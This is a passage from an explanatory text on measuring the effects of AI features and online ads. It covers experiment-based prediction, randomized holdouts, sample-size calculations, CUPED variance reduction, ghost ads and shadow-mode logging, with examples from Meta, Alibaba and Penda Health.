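A company that has run many experiments can use them to estimate effects in cases it never tested. In *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) treat each campaign as one observation instead of matching individual people. They use past experiments to fit a model that predicts a campaign's measured effect per dollar from its features, then apply the model to campaigns that had no holdout.

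The features include settings, such as the budget and target audience, and results known only afterwards, such as how many people saw the ad, how many converted, and the number of last-click conversions. The last-click count is a biased measure of the ad's effect, but it can still be a good predictor because the experiments show how large the bias tends to be for each kind of campaign. On average, last-click conversions were 1.2 times the incremental ones in e-commerce and 2.0 times in travel. The estimate from a count of 1,200 would therefore be about 1,000 incremental conversions for an online shop but only 600 for a travel company. The model makes many such corrections at once.

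Gordon and colleagues tested the method on 2,226 results from Meta's ad experiments. For results not used to fit the model, its predictions explained 88% of the variation in incremental conversions per dollar, compared with 19% for the raw last-click count. The improvement was smaller for decisions about whether a campaign had met a target. On those, the predictions differed from the experiments in 8–12% of campaigns, and last-click counts differed in 12–20%. Amazon uses a version of the method in its advertising business, and Gordon and Zettelmeyer hold appointments at Amazon.

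The method works only if the tested campaigns resemble the untested ones and the link between features and effects stays the same over time. The share of variation explained dropped from 81% to 60% when a model trained on 2019 campaigns was used to predict 2020 campaigns, and to 56% when a model trained without travel companies was used to predict travel campaigns. For small advertisers, a model trained only on larger ones explained just 30%.

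### How many AI experiments this would take

Gordon and colleagues suggest that the approach could work outside advertising if similar features are available, but they tested it only on ads. Their results give a rough idea of how many experiments it would need. The model explained 37% of the variation with 50 past results to learn from, 72% with 400, and 81% with 1,600. Each experiment had at least a million people in its treatment group, which made its result more precise.

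For AI, this probably means several hundred randomized trials that measure the same outcomes in the same way. A retailer that has tested its shopping assistant five times has far too few. A software vendor that supplies assistants to hundreds of shops could run enough trials by withholding the assistant from a small random share of visitors at each shop. It would have to include ordinary clients as well as volunteers, because a shop that volunteers may expect a good result. The trials would be most useful if the effect differed a lot between shops. If every assistant raised sales by about 3%, the average of past trials would predict the next case as well as an elaborate model.

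*Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (Konitzer, 2026) describes a way to build up such a stock automatically. Whenever a company sends a campaign to a new audience, a formula turns each customer's ID and a key for that audience into a number from 0 to 99. Customers with numbers below a set threshold become the holdout. Each audience has its own key, so the same people do not end up in every holdout. Konitzer works for GrowthLoop, a marketing software company that already uses this design. The paper also proposes using the results to predict effects for individuals, but it only outlines a simulation for testing those predictions. Even if the predictions were poor, the holdouts would be useful for measuring the effects of AI.

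Prediction would probably be harder for AI than for Facebook ads, because AI systems change so fast. If an advertising model lost about a quarter of its accuracy over a gap of one year, trials of last year's chatbot may be a poor guide to this year's. The vendor would need to keep running new trials and drop old ones. Gordon and colleagues also warn that last-click counts may be much less informative for search ads than for ads in a social media feed, where people are mostly browsing. People tend to open a chatbot with a purpose, as they do a search engine, so the number of purchases that follow a chat could also be less informative.

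### Adjusting for the use of AI

Software determines who sees a Facebook ad, and some of the numbers it uses are logged, whereas users of most AI tools choose when to use them, usually with a particular task in mind. A programmer may give an AI agent a routine change and keep a puzzling bug, even though the company's records list both as tickets of the same size. A shopper may open the assistant because a birthday is two days away. Company logs probably capture these reasons even less well than Facebook's logs capture its auctions, so adjustment may leave at least as much selection as it does with Facebook ads.

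Chat transcripts show what users wanted, but an analyst can't match on them because non-users have none. Matching on other behaviour during the visit can remove part of the assistant's effect, as when the assistant leads people to look at more products and the analyst compares them with non-users who looked at just as many. The safe choice is to match only on what happened before the first use.

The Facebook results also bear on Amazon's estimate that Rufus brings in $10 billion a year, because double machine learning is one of the methods Amazon's researchers have published for such estimates. Amazon's search and purchase histories probably reveal more about what a customer is about to buy than Facebook's records do, so Amazon's errors may be smaller. Still, Facebook's estimates were several times too high even with 5,000 features per person. If Amazon's figure comes from adjustment alone,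 it could be too high by a similar factor.

Adjustment is less risky for tools with large effects. In the regression of wages on schooling, Lewis and colleagues estimated the bias at about an eighth of the effect. Selection is similarly unlikely to explain all of a very large adjusted gain from a programming tool. Regressions that compare firms with and without AI are less reliable, because better management can easily produce a few points of growth.

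Analysts can partly check their adjustment by applying it to an outcome that the system could not have changed. For example, Lewis and colleagues suggest testing whether film ads appear to increase searches for "car rental". For a shopping assistant, a natural choice is purchases in the month before customers first tried it, as long as the analyst has not already matched on those purchases. If users were already buying more than their matches, the adjustment has failed. Passing the test is weaker evidence that the adjustment worked, because the test cannot detect an intention to buy that arose on the day customers first tried the assistant.

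Adjustment is much more promising when a fixed rule decides who gets the AI. Suppose a company installs an assistant at each of its call centres when the centre's old software contract runs out. The analyst then knows why some centres got it early and can check whether contract dates are related to performance. A strict cut-off is harder because it removes overlap. If all agents with more than two years' service get the assistant and nobody else does, there are no experienced agents without it to serve as a comparison. The analyst can instead compare agents just above the cut-off with agents just below it, who should be similar, but the result applies only to agents with about two years' service.

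A good rule for assigning access helps only if managers follow it, since making an exception for a keen team brings selection back. The analyst also has to compare everyone who had access with everyone who did not, because agents with access still choose when to use the assistant.

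## Randomized holdouts and the sample size they need

The most reliable way to measure an AI system's effect is to choose at random who gets it. A shop can find out how its assistant affects sales by hiding it from a random 5% of customers and comparing their purchases with everyone else's. Because the holdout shows what customers do without the assistant, the shop doesn't need to match similar customers or model what they would have bought. But the shop has to keep the assistant from affecting the holdout and include enough customers to detect a difference in sales.

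### Setting up a holdout

The company first chooses the unit to randomize. A single visit is usually too small. A customer might ask the assistant about tents on Monday and then buy one on Tuesday in a visit without the assistant, and the sale would count for the holdout. Randomizing customers avoids this. Inside a firm, a worker with an AI tool may pass its answers on to colleagues in the holdout, so whole teams can be a better unit. A vendor that sells software to businesses may have to randomize customer accounts, because colleagues share a contract and will notice if only some of them have a feature. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends matching the unit to the ways in which participants affect one another.

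Larger units are fewer and often very unequal. *Enterprise Experimentation with Hierarchical Entities* (2025) describes this problem for accounts and contracts, where the result can depend on which group the biggest client lands in. The analysis also has to use the same unit as the randomization. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) studies a 2024 trial of an AI agent at Alibaba, in which 647 customer-service workers handled 680,676 chats. Chats handled by the same worker resemble each other, so the trial provides much less information than 680,676 unrelated chats would.

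Next, the company permanently assigns each unit to a group, usually by hashing its ID. GrowthLoop, for example, hashes customer IDs into numbers from 0 to 99. Customers with numbers below 5 form a 5% holdout. The same ID always gives the same number, so customers stay in the same group across visits. But someone who shops on a phone and a laptop without logging in has two IDs and may end up in both groups.

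The company then checks the split. Out of a million customers, about 50,000 should be in the holdout. Chance would produce a count of 49,000 or fewer only about twice in a million trials, so it is more likely that a fault is dropping people from the records. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of two ads that should have had equal numbers of views but had 65,495 and 83,331. The comparison was not a randomized experiment, because Google's software had chosen whom to show each ad.

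An A/A test, which compares the two groups while neither has the assistant, can find faults that a head count misses. The company can also split last month's customers 1,000 times, using a different hashing key each time. By chance, about 50 of these splits should show a significant difference at the 5% level. If 200 do, the company is underestimating its uncertainty, perhaps because it counts visits as if they were separate people.

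Before the launch, the company writes down one primary outcome and an end date. If it tracks 20 unrelated outcomes, an assistant with no effect has a 64% chance of appearing to change at least one. When the trial ends, the company estimates the intention-to-treat effect by comparing everyone in one group with everyone in the other, including customers who never opened the assistant. Excluding people who would never have been exposed makes the estimate more precise, but only if the company can identify them in both groups.

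### How many people it takes

Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. To detect it usually means to get a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero. For 80% power, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 16 × (standard deviation / effect)²

The standard deviation measures how much individual outcomes vary around the average. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023) call the formula a widely used rule of thumb.

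The 16 comes from the standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the gap between two group averages. With n people in each group, it equals the standard deviation times √(2/n). A result is significant at the 5% level if the measured gap is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of trials to reach that threshold, the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.8 standard errors in total. Setting the effect equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives a factor of 15.7, which rounds to 16.

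If the standard deviation of customer spending is about ten times the mean, it is 200 times the size of a 5% effect, and a trial to detect that effect needs 16 × 200² = 640,000 people per group. For workers whose output has a standard deviation equal to its mean, the standard deviation is only 20 times a 5% effect, and the trial needs 6,400 people per group.

Conversion rates fall in between. If 5% of customers buy, the standard deviation is √(0.05 × 0.95), or about 0.22, and detecting a rise to 5.25% takes about 122,000 people per group. *Designing Experiments to Measure Incrementality on Facebook* (Liu, Bettaney and Chamberlain, 2018) calculates that a one-sided test, which looks only for increases, needs about 204,000 people in total to detect the same 5% relative lift and almost 5 million to detect a 1% lift.

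Halving the effect quadruples the number of people required, so low take-up means a trial needs a much larger sample. Suppose a tenth of spending comes from customers who open the assistant, and the assistant raises their spending by 20%. The average effect across all customers is then 2%, and the trial needs 4 million people per group.

A trial that is too small will miss most real effects and exaggerate the ones it finds, because only an unusually large estimate can reach significance. Kohavi and colleagues investigated a published claim, based on 919 visits, that rounding the corners of a website's buttons increased clicks by 55%. Their three replications, with more than seven million users in total, found a combined lift of 0.21%, which was not significant. In their experience, changes to websites typically have effects of less than 1%. A 50% sales lift from an AI assistant in a trial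 with 1,000 shoppers deserves similar suspicion, even though an assistant is a much bigger change than a rounded button.

### Why profit is so hard to measure

*The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analyses 25 randomized experiments with ads for US retailers and brokerages. Most of the experiments reached millions of customers, but the median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. With an interval that wide, an advertiser whose estimated return was 25% could not rule out a 25% loss or a 75% profit.

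The intervals were wide because sales to individuals are very noisy. In any two weeks, most people buy nothing from a given retailer and a few spend a lot, and people also differ in how much they usually spend. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), reports that only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. To distinguish a 10% return from breaking even, the median retail experiment would have had to be 61 times larger. For the financial firms the factor was 1,241, because a person either opens a lucrative account or brings in nothing.

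Because of the same noise, a small uncorrected bias can exceed the whole effect. In the retail ad campaign described earlier, which uses typical figures from Lewis and Rao's experiments, a profitable ad adds 35 cents per customer, while spending has a standard deviation of $75. If an analyst without an experiment compares equal numbers of people who saw the ad and people who did not, an unrecorded difference between the groups that explains just 0.01% of the variation in spending would create a false gap of $1.50 in average spending, more than four times the true effect.

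A trial of an AI system can therefore be large enough to measure conversion but much too small to measure profit. Suppose a shopping assistant has the same costs and benefits as that ad campaign, so the shop gains 17.5 cents per customer and spends 14, for a profit of 3.5 cents. If spending has a standard deviation of $70 and the shop keeps half of each dollar, its margin has a standard deviation of $35, which is 1,000 times the profit. Detecting that profit would take 16 million people per group. A shop with 300,000 customers could show that its assistant raises conversion from 5% to 5.25% and still not know whether the assistant is profitable.

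The shop can estimate the profit by multiplying the number of extra orders by its average margin per order. This assumes the extra orders are as profitable as the others, but they may be smaller or customers may return them more often.

Effects on time per task and output per worker are easier to detect, because these outcomes vary less than spending and AI may change them more. If the standard deviation equals the mean, detecting a 25% gain in output takes only 256 workers per group. Effects on profit are harder to detect here too, since profit also depends on prices, wages and what the firm does with the time saved. Often the firm cannot calculate profit for individual workers.

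Unlike an ad campaign, an assistant stays switched on, so its effect need not fade after two weeks, and purchases average out over a longer trial. In the longest campaign that Lewis and Rao studied, which ran for more than three months, customers spent $126 on average with a standard deviation of $490, so the ratio of standard deviation to mean was 3.9 instead of 10. At that ratio, detecting a 5% effect on spending takes about 97,000 people per group.

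### Using earlier data to reduce noise

Companies can also use data from before the trial to reduce the sample they need. The most common method is CUPED (controlled-experiment using pre-experiment data). If someone spent $40 more than average last month, and each extra dollar last month predicts 50 cents extra this month, the analyst subtracts $20 from their spending this month, leaving the part that last month's spending did not predict.

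Adjusting for past outcomes multiplies the variance (the square of the standard deviation) by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between past and current outcomes. The required sample shrinks in proportion, so a correlation of 0.7 roughly halves it. *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) names Netflix, Microsoft and Meta among the method's users.

Adjusting for past behaviour failed to remove selection bias in the Facebook tests, but in a randomized holdout it only has to remove noise, because randomization has already made the groups comparable on average. If past spending is a poor predictor, the estimate is less precise but still unbiased in a large trial. As with matching, the data have to come from before the launch.

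The method helps less with sales than with workers' output. Past sales reduced the variance by at most 40% in Lewis and Rao's experiments, which would cut the required sample from 640,000 people per group to 384,000. Past data would have to explain 99% of the variation to make the confidence interval ten times narrower. Workers' output may be much more stable from month to month. If the correlation between past and current output is 0.9, the required sample falls from 6,400 workers per group to about 1,200.

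New customers have no history to adjust for, and a few very large orders can swamp any prediction. *Improving Sensitivity in A/B Tests* (2025) reports that, in practice, CUPED often cannot reduce the sample needed for outcomes like revenue to a practical size. The paper therefore combines CUPED with trimming, which drops the most extreme values. Trimming makes the estimate more precise but slightly changes what it measures, because it excludes the biggest spenders, who may account for much of a shop's profit.

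The adjustment occasionally increases the standard error. At ByteDance, a common version that uses one slope for both groups more than tripled it in about 0.1% of experiments. Zhang and colleagues recommend estimating a separate slope for each group.

### Measuring many launches together

A company that launches new AI features every few weeks may care more about their combined effect than about the effect of each one. It can measure this by withholding all of the features from the same group of users. According to Statsig's *Don’t be a Holdout holdout*, most product teams on Facebook's main app set aside 1–5% of users for six months, compare them with everyone else at the end, and then start again with a new group.

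Adding up the results of separate trials usually overstates the total effect. Companies keep the features whose trials went well, and some of those trials went well by luck. *MUSE* (2025) credits Lee and Shen (2018) with showing how adding up only the significant results inflates the total. GrowthBook, which sells experimentation software, reports that at Airbnb the sum was twice the effect measured with a holdout, and still 1.3 times that effect after a statistical correction. Features can also interfere with each other. Spotify's *What is a Holdout Group?* mentions features that had positive effects individually but a negative effect together.

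Spotify's *Cumulative holdback evaluations* recommends an extra step at the end of the quarter, which is to give all the quarter's changes to a random half of the holdout and compare the two halves. Both halves have had the same experience up to then, but one half receives the changes all at once, so its first reaction may differ from that of users who received them one by one. The guide also warns against leaving out changes that seem too small to matter.

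Zhou and colleagues note that equal groups need the fewest people in total, but a small holdout deprives fewer people of the feature. To match the precision of two groups of 640,000, a 5% holdout needs about 337,000 people without the feature and 6.4 million with it, so small holdouts suit only companies with a great many customers.

Sharing one control group reduces the number of groups needed to compare several versions of a feature. Testing three versions of an assistant takes four groups instead of six. *Always-On Experimentation* (Sandoval, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the control group runs continuously while the company adds and removes versions. The company randomizes again whenever the set of versions changes, and compares each version only with the control group from the same period. Otherwise, a rise in spending from Christmas shopping could be attributed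 to a version added in November. One drawback of sharing is that if the control group happens to spend unusually little, every version looks better than it is.

### What goes wrong during a trial

People in the holdout may use other AI tools. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told all participants not to seek outside help. An estimated 13% of the control group used AI anyway. The researchers had direct evidence for 6%, and another 7% had left the page and then added a suspiciously large amount of text. AI use in the two groups differed by about 70 percentage points instead of 100. If the measured effect shrinks in proportion, the trial needs about twice as many people to detect it.

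Contamination of this kind is hard to prevent at work because employees can open a chatbot on their phones, and some software developers refuse to take part in trials that could leave them without AI. If the control group uses other AI tools, the trial measures only what the company's tool adds to them. This is the right figure for deciding whether to buy licences, but it understates AI's total contribution. Asking both groups which tools they use at least shows how widespread the contamination is.

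The feature may also change during the study, for example because the vendor updates the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the model version throughout. The result is then clear, but it may describe a version that the vendor has since withdrawn. If the company accepts the updates, the comparison between the groups remains fair, but the result describes several versions. The company can compare the groups separately before and after each update, although each comparison will be less precise.

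Some effects fade as the novelty wears off. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms. Notification badges at Pinterest first raised daily users by 7%, but the effect later fell to 2.5%. Fading may not change the decision to launch. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Fading matters more if a company multiplies an AI system's gain from the first two weeks by 26 and reports the result as the yearly benefit.

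Other effects appear only after the trial ends. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021), from Microsoft, treats both patterns as users learning over time. When Facebook began to send only the most relevant notifications, people at first spent less time on the site, but after a year they spent more than the control group. Pandora, a music service, found that the effects of changing the number of ads could more than double between the second month and the end of the first year. Workers may similarly need months to learn which tasks to give an AI agent, and firms may need longer to reorganize around it. The treatment period in the Alibaba trial lasted 17 days, which was too short to capture much of this.

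Managers often end trials early. Alibaba gave the agent to all its workers the day after the trial ended, which left no control group for later comparisons. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports a trial with 24 weeks of follow-up, which five firms left before the end. Sigerson and colleagues add that teams usually stop tests with very large effects, good or bad, so long-running tests are not typical.

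Stopping a test as soon as the result looks good is worse, because it creates false successes. If a manager checks a useless feature ten times at equal intervals and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false finding rises from 5% to about 19%. Special tests let a company check as often as it likes because they require stronger evidence at each check. Sandoval and colleagues tried such a method in simulations based on headline tests from the website Upworthy. It kept the share of false discoveries below the intended 5%, while methods without the corrections did about ten times worse.

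### What a holdout costs

For most commercial features, withholding a useful one from a holdout costs little compared with running a useless one, although this withholding is the usual objection to holdouts. If the assistant makes 3.5 cents per customer in two weeks, withholding it from a holdout of 337,000 people for that long costs the shop about $12,000. If it has no effect on sales, giving it to the other 6.4 million customers wastes 14 cents each, or about $900,000 every two weeks. A trial of this size would probably distinguish a 5% rise in sales from no effect, but it could not confirm a profit of 3.5 cents per customer.

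A holdout test loses fewer sales when the feature has a larger effect. Doubling the effect doubles the sales lost per person in the holdout, but the holdout needs only a quarter as many people, so the total loss halves.

Long holdouts have other drawbacks. Engineers have to keep the old version working, and people in the holdout miss every improvement. *SQR* (2018) warns that nobody learns anything from most long-term holdouts. It recommends them only for a clear reason, such as that users need time to discover a feature, or that a large measured gain is about to go into the company's financial forecasts. Many AI features meet one of these conditions. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks but conclude that even a few long trials are worth running, because they show whether short trials can predict long-run effects.

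Withholding a feature that protects people, such as fraud detection or a warning about a dangerous drug combination, may do serious harm, so a company should keep the holdout small and agree beforehand on when to end it.

A company gives up little by running a holdout when it cannot give the tool to everyone at once. The firms in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* had a limited number of licences and allocated some of them by lottery. A firm with 50 licences to allocate this way had to recruit at least 100 workers, at least 50 of whom would have gone without a licence anyway.

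## Ghost ads and the logging of would-be exposure

A trial of an AI feature usually includes many people who never see it. Suppose an online shop's AI assistant appears only when a customer has opened three similar products, which 5% of customers do. The other 95% have the same experience in the treatment group as in the holdout, so comparing their purchases can't show the assistant's effect, and chance differences in what they buy add noise to the comparison. The shop would get a more precise estimate by leaving them out. But although it knows which customers in the treatment group saw the assistant, it can't tell who in the holdout would have seen it.

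Online advertisers have the same problem on a larger scale, because a campaign may reach 3% or fewer of the people who were online while it ran. Johnson (2023) points out in *Inferno* that advertisers, users, algorithms and market competition jointly determine who sees a display ad. Advertisers therefore cannot identify these people in advance.

### Charity ads as a stand-in

The older remedy is to show the holdout an unrelated ad, often for a charity, with the same settings as the advertiser's campaign. If the platform delivers both ads in the same way, the people in the holdout who see the charity ad are the ones who would have seen the advertiser's ad. The analyst compares them with the people outside the holdout who saw the advertiser's ad and ignores everyone else.

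This works when a platform allocates ads by fixed criteria, such as age or type of website, but fails when an algorithm learns who responds to each ad. *Ghost Ads* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2016) gives the example of Louboutin, a maker of expensive shoes, and a charity that rescues sea turtles. The algorithm shows the shoe ad mostly to people who like fashion and the turtle ad mostly to people who like nature.

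Suppose 2% of fashion lovers and 0.5% of nature lovers buy the shoes, whichever ad they see. If fashion lovers make up 80% of the shoe ad's viewers and 30% of the turtle ad's viewers, then 1.7% of the shoe ad's viewers and 0.95% of the turtle ad's viewers buy the shoes. The shoe ad appears to raise sales by 79%, although it has no effect, because the analyst is comparing two subsets that the algorithm picked after a fair coin toss.

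Google found a way to stop its algorithm from distinguishing between the two ads, so both reached the same kinds of people. But these people were a mixture of shoe lovers and turtle lovers, so the result did not apply to the campaign Louboutin would actually run.

Charity ads have two other drawbacks. Somebody has to pay for them, and they keep competitors out of the slot. If Louboutin stops advertising, another shoe brand may take the slot and win the customer. A test that uses charity ads as the control leaves out that loss, so it may understate what the shoe ad is worth.

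The same algorithms affect tests that compare two versions of an ad. Burtch (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, examined 3,204 tests with a no-ad control group and found no meaningful imbalance between the audiences. In 181,890 tests of one ad against another, the audiences clearly differed. Meta intends this, because it shows advertisers how each ad performs in practice. But a firm that compares an AI-written ad with a human-written one this way measures the combined effect of the text and the audience the algorithm found for each ad.

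### How ghost ads work

A ghost ad is a record that a person in the holdout would have been shown the ad at that moment. When someone in the holdout opens a page with an ad slot, the platform takes three steps:

1. It simulates the auction for the slot with the Louboutin ad included.
2. If Louboutin wins the simulation, the platform logs a ghost ad.
3. It runs the real auction without Louboutin and shows the winner's ad, which may be for a competitor.

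After the campaign, the analyst compares people in the treatment group who saw the Louboutin ad with people in the holdout who have a logged ghost ad. The analyst counts only purchases made after each person's first ad or ghost ad, because an ad cannot affect earlier purchases.

Nobody has to pay for charity ads, and people in the holdout see whatever they would have seen if Louboutin had not advertised. The algorithm also has only one campaign to optimize, so it selects the same kinds of people in both groups.

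The two groups match exactly only up to the first ad. Someone who clicks on it and visits the shop may then get many more ads, and someone who buys may get none. A ghost ad cannot cause a click, so the later records diverge. Comparing people who saw ten ads with people who have ten ghost ads would therefore be wrong, but it is still fair to compare everyone who saw at least one ad with everyone who has at least one ghost ad.

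### When a publisher can refuse the ad

When Google's display network proposes an ad, the website's publisher can refuse it, for example because the bid is below a secret minimum price, and Google then fills the slot with something else. People in the treatment group therefore see the ad only if the publisher accepts it. In the holdout group, ghost ads would also be logged for people for whom the publisher would have refused the ad, so the people logged there would not match those who saw the ad in the treatment group.

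Predicted ghost ads solve this by running the simulated auction in both groups. The platform flags everyone for whom the ad wins the simulation and only then runs the real auction, with the ad excluded for the holdout. The analyst compares all flagged people in the treatment group with all flagged people in the holdout, including those in the treatment group who never saw the ad because a publisher refused it. Dividing by the share who did see it gives the effect of actual exposure:

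effect of seeing the ad = difference between the flagged groups ÷ share of the flagged treatment group who saw the ad

This is the calculation for the local average treatment effect described earlier, applied to flagged people instead of the offer's whole audience. Johnson and colleagues warn against comparing people who saw the ad with flagged people in the holdout, because this brings back selection bias whenever the flag predicts exposure imperfectly.

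The prediction can be very accurate. In their own experiment, 99.9% of flagged people in the treatment group saw the ad. The simulation missed 3.2% of the people who saw the ad, but those people saw only 1.5 ads each on average, compared with about 20 for flagged people.

### What the ad experiments found

That experiment tested retargeting, advertising to people who have already visited the advertiser's site. An online sports retailer showed ads to people who had recently looked at its products. These people often buy even without seeing an ad, so comparing them with ordinary web users would be a very poor measure of the ads' effect.

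The two-week trial in 2014 included 566,377 flagged people, 70% of them in the treatment group. The 2016 draft reports that the ads raised site visits by 17.2%, transactions by 12.0% and sales by 10.8%. Without the flags, the variance of the estimates would have been 6 to 16 times larger, and the retailer would have needed a sample larger by about the same factor to get the same precision. Google's *A Revolution in Measuring Ad Effectiveness*, which promotes the method to advertisers, puts the gain in precision at up to 50 times.

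Even so, the trial did not settle whether the ads were profitable. They cost $30,500 and added about $110,000 in sales, so the retailer would break even if it kept 28 cents of each extra dollar. But the 95% confidence interval for those sales runs from about $47,000 to $172,000, which corresponds to a break-even share ranging from 64 cents down to 18.

In *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover*, Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2017) analyse 432 later trials that used predicted ghost ads on Google's network, with an average of four million people each. The median lift was 17% in site visits and 8% in conversions, which include sign-ups and searches for a store's location as well as purchases. As a check, the researchers compared the ghost-ad estimates with intention-to-treat estimates from the same trials. The two differed significantly in 5% of trials, about what chance would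 produce.

Estimated lifts in conversions varied widely between advertisers, with the middle 80% running from −9% to +83%, partly because of noise. Only 53 of the 184 trials that measured conversions found a significant increase, so ghost ads reduce noise but do not eliminate it. The advertisers had asked to take part, so the median lift may not apply to others.

Extra visitors were less likely to convert than ordinary ones. In the median trial, a 10% lift in visitors came with only a 5.8% lift in the number of people who converted. A shop could similarly overestimate the extra sales from an AI assistant if it measures how many more people the assistant brings to its product pages and assumes they buy at the usual rate.

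### Logging when an AI assistant would have appeared

The same method works for an AI feature that appears under a condition the system can check. In the shop whose assistant appears after a customer opens three similar products, the software checks this condition for every customer and logs each time it is met. It looks up the customer's group only after logging this, then shows the assistant to customers in the treatment group and the ordinary page to those in the holdout.

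Suppose each group has a million customers. Without the assistant, 4% of all customers buy, as do 8% of those who would trigger it. The assistant raises the purchase rate among customers who trigger it by 0.4 percentage points.

| | All customers | Triggered customers |
|---|---|---|
| People per group | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Effect on the conversion rate | 0.02 points | 0.4 points |
| Extra purchases | 200 | 200 |
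| Typical chance gap in purchases | 277 | 86 |
| t-statistic | 0.7 | 2.3 |

The t-statistic is the effect divided by its standard error, and it must be at least 1.96 for a result to be significant. Both comparisons contain the same 200 extra purchases, but among all customers, chance typically produces a larger gap than that. A trial that compares all customers would detect the effect about 11% of the time, while one that compares only triggered customers would detect it about 64% of the time. To reach 64%, the full comparison would need about ten million customers per group.

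*Zero to Hero* (Deng, Kanai and colleagues, 2021) gives a rule of thumb under which a 5% trigger rate reduces the variance about twentyfold. The reduction here is only about tenfold because purchases have nearly twice the variance among triggered customers as among all customers. The shop multiplies the 0.4-point effect by the 5% trigger rate to get the average effect on all customers.

The log also provides two checks. The number of customers who triggered the assistant should be about the same in both groups, and a gap of more than about 600 would suggest a fault. Customers who never triggered it should buy at the same rate in both groups. If they don't, the assistant may be affecting them in some other way, perhaps through an announcement on the home page.

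As with ads, only the first trigger is safe to compare, because the assistant may lead customers to open more products, which would trigger it again.

Logging would-be exposure takes almost no extra computation if a simple rule triggers the assistant, but if the AI itself decides when to step in, the company has to run the model for the holdout too. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, did this in early 2025 with a tool that reviews clinicians' notes and raises a red alert when it detects a serious problem. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, reports that half of the clinicians at each clinic got the alerts, while for the others the tool ran in "shadow mode", logging the alerts without showing them.

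Penda used the log to track how often a visit ended with a red alert still unresolved. In the first month, the rate was only slightly lower among clinicians who saw the alerts than among those who did not. The alerts were generally sound, so Penda concluded that clinicians were often ignoring them and began to coach the clinicians who had the tool. Without the shadow log, Penda would not have known how many problems clinicians fixed unprompted.

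But comparing only visits with a red alert would have been risky. Missing vital signs trigger a red alert, so clinicians who learn from earlier alerts to record vital signs will trigger fewer. Their remaining red alerts may then come from harder cases than those in the shadow log. Because Penda randomized clinicians rather than visits, the safe comparison includes all their visits.

Shadow mode also raises an ethical problem, because the clinic records possible errors without showing them to the clinician. This is another reason to keep such a holdout small and short when the warnings concern safety.

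A company doesn't need to log would-be exposure if it randomizes people when they trigger the feature. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at The Washington Post that assigned readers to a group when they first used the site's search box. The sales-agent trial in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* similarly randomized only shoppers who had opened a pre-sale chat. This works if people can reach the trigger without AI, as they can with a search box. But it misses readers who would search only because they had heard about the AI answers.

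### When people choose to use AI

Would-be exposure logging works only when the system decides who is exposed to the AI. If customers have to click a button to open the assistant, those in the holdout group have no button, and simulation can't identify which of them would have clicked. Johnson and colleagues make the same point about ads, where a platform can work out who would have seen an ad but not who would have clicked on it.

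The analyst can still use the random offer as an instrument, dividing the intention-to-treat effect by the difference in use rates as before. If 5% of the treatment group opens the assistant, nobody in the holdout can, and purchases rise by 0.02 percentage points overall, the effect on users is 0.02 ÷ 0.05 = 0.4 percentage points. This matches the estimate in the trigger example, but its t-statistic is still only 0.7. Dividing by 0.05 multiplies both the effect and its standard error by twenty, so it doesn't remove the noise from the 95% who never open the assistant.

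*Generative AI in Action* reports an experiment with 5,940 customer-service agents at Alibaba. Agents with access to the AI assistant used its suggestions in 29% of their chats on an average day. Access cut the time needed to identify a customer's problem by 7.9%, and the estimated effect of use was a 27.6% cut. The second figure is for an agent who goes from using AI in no chats to using it in all of them. Few agents did that, so the estimate depends on the gain growing in proportion to use. If agents chose the chats where AI helped most, using it in every chat would cut the time by less than 27.6%.

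As explained earlier, the division is valid only if the offer discourages nobody from using AI and affects the outcome only through use. The researchers tested the second condition on the roughly 18% of treated agents who never used a suggestion. If merely having the assistant on screen changed how people worked, these agents' results should have changed too. The test found no significant effect, but with only about 520 such agents, it could have missed a small one.

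Once coaching began at Penda, clinicians with the AI tool got weekly feedback, encouragement from colleagues and a ranking of how well they responded to alerts, as well as the alerts themselves. Dividing the effect of access by the use rate would therefore attribute the effects of the coaching to the alerts. The intention-to-treat effect is still valid, but it is the effect of the tool and the coaching together.

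Deng and colleagues at Airbnb recover some of the lost precision when use is voluntary. They reweight the holdout group to resemble the people in the treatment group who declined the feature. The feature should have had no effect on these decliners, so any remaining difference in outcomes between them and the reweighted holdout should be noise. Much of the same noise is in the overall comparison, so the analyst can subtract it.

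In a trial with 2.5 million users, 5% of the treatment group activated a new feature. Ordinary adjustment for past behaviour reduced the variance by a factor of 8.5. The first version of the new method reduced it by a factor of 125, but its estimate would have been biased, because a gap that should have been noise was far too large to be due to chance. After the researchers also matched on how active people were during the trial, the gap was consistent with chance, and the variance was still 59 times lower than in the simple comparison. Matching on behaviour during the trial is valid here because neither decliners nor the holdout had used the feature. But an analyst who keeps adjusting until the gap looks like noise may still leave some bias in the estimate. An AI button that distracts people who never click it would also undermine the method.

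### Why "engaged" users are not comparable

Companies often limit the analysis of a trial to engaged users, such as customers who viewed at least five products. If the AI changes who becomes engaged, the engaged users in the two groups are no longer comparable, even though this restriction seems to remove the same noise as a trigger log and can be applied to both groups.

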